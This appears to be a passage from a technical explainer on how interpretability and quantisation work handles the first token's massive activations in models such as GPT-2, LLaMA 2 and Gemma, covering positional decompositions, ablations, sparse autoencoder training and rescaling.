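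The size of the positional part differs even more between models. Song and Zhong divided its largest singular value by that of all the vectors with the overall mean subtracted. On web text, the ratio averaged over layers was 0.84 in GPT-2 and 0.14 in Llama 2, so subtracting positional means changes GPT-2's activations far more than Llama 2's. The information that distinguishes one token from another at the same position in the same text mostly stays in resid, which Song and Zhong studied less closely.

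They used their decomposition and also excluded the first position from their measurements, so the decomposition doesn't replace excluding it. They describe the first token as a likely artefact that attracts much of the attention and distorts plots, and they cite Vig and Belinkov (2019), who had also excluded it.

Song and Zhong's results for Llama 2 suggest that even this was not enough. They report the stable rank of the positional vectors, which is their total squared norm divided by the largest squared singular value, and equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one direction. On web text, GPT-2's stable rank was about 2 in most layers. Llama 2's fell from 52 at the input to between 1.00 and 1.05 at the next eleven layers in their table. A likely reason is that LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break. That token occurs at different positions in different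 texts, so averaging over texts would spread its direction across many of the positional means. A norm threshold would have removed these tokens before averaging.

### Deleting the token or the massive activation

Deleting the first token from the input is different from dropping its row from the activation matrix after the run. If we delete "The" from "The cat sat down", the model processes "cat sat down". The token "cat" then receives GPT-2's first position vector and can attend only to itself, so it will probably become the attention sink and acquire the massive activation. The new matrix would then have an unusual first row again. The other words also move one position earlier and lose "The" from their context. Dropping the row after the run removes the unusual row without changing the others.

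Removing the massive activation while the model is running can do far more damage, as the 2024 experiment on LLaMA2-13B showed. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive values to zero, and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting four ordinary values to zero had no such effect. Replacing the massive values with their averages was harmless in both models, so an analyst who has to change them during a run should use the averages.

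The later ablation by Oh and colleagues fits this result. A finished model can depend heavily on its massive activation, but the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained from scratch show that a model trained differently doesn't need one. An analyst can still remove the value from a recorded matrix, because editing a copy of the activations can't affect the model.

### What sparse autoencoder projects do

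People who train sparse autoencoders face the same choice with far more data. An autoencoder computes feature strengths f from an activation vector x, and a rebuilt vector x̂ from f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here the matrices W and biases b are learned, and σ sets weak features to zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe more than 400 such autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They train each one to minimise

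‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features and λ is the penalty for each.

Lieberum and colleagues do not collect activations from BOS, end-of-sequence or padding tokens. They also leave special tokens out when they average their evaluation results. Before training, they divide the remaining activations by one fixed number so that the mean squared norm is 1 and the same settings work across layers.

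Their smallest autoencoders have about 16,000 features, so using one for the BOS token would hardly matter, but the token's effect on scale could matter much more. Suppose they kept the BOS token in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and it had a norm of 3,000 while the others had 100. Dividing every vector by the fixed number that makes the overall mean squared norm 1 would then give the ordinary vectors a mean squared norm of only 0.53. The penalty for each active feature would be almost twice as large relative to the squared norm of the vector it helps rebuild, so the autoencoder would probably use fewer features per token and could learn different ones.

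This comes from arithmetic, not measurement. Lieberum and colleagues state the exclusion as a rule when describing their training and don't compare it there with training on all tokens.

Because the autoencoder was trained without the BOS token, it never learned to rebuild that token's vector, and the features it assigns to the token may be meaningless. Anyone who puts rebuilt vectors back into the model should keep the original vector at the BOS token, because a poor copy of a massive activation could do as much harm as setting it to zero. Since the filter removes only BOS tokens, it would leave in the first position of a sequence that starts with an ordinary word, as GPT-2's usually do.

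Other projects rescale the activations instead. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) trains autoencoders on GPT-2 small after scaling the activations to a norm of √768 (about 27.7), probably for each vector separately. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) rescales each token separately, multiplying its vector by √d/‖x‖ before encoding and restoring the original length after decoding.

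With this method, the analyst doesn't need to identify the unusual tokens in advance, and a long vector can't dominate the training. But it can still dominate an error measured after the original lengths are restored. A 1 per cent error in a vector of length 3,000 has a squared size of 900, while a 10 per cent error in a vector of length 100 has a squared size of 100. The analyst should therefore report reconstruction errors separately for the first position.

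Shafran and colleagues don't mention any special treatment of the BOS token or the first position when they describe their semi-NMF data and training. Their 200 training sentences are short, so first positions, if included, would make up a much larger share of the rows than in Gemma Scope's 1,024-token sequences. Anyone reusing their factors should check the factors' strengths at the first position.

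### When the first position should stay in

An analyst who studies attention sinks needs to keep the first position, because it receives the attention. It should also be kept when studying how a model represents position. Song and Zhong split attention scores into parts that depend on position, on context or on both. In more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the part that depends only on position favours a token's own position at over 80 per cent of positions. Such a method could also help explain why the first token is special, but only if the analyst keeps that token. Ideally, the analyst would report it separately from the smooth curve that the other tokens form.

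The first position also matters for quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. If a residual stream contains a value of 3,000 at the first position and an 8-bit format has 127 steps on each side of zero, each step must cover about 24. An ordinary value of 3 then rounds to zero. An engineer who left out the first position would choose a much finer scale and discover only when the model ran that the largest values didn't fit. Using a separate scale for each token protects the other positions, but the small values at the first position would still round to zero.
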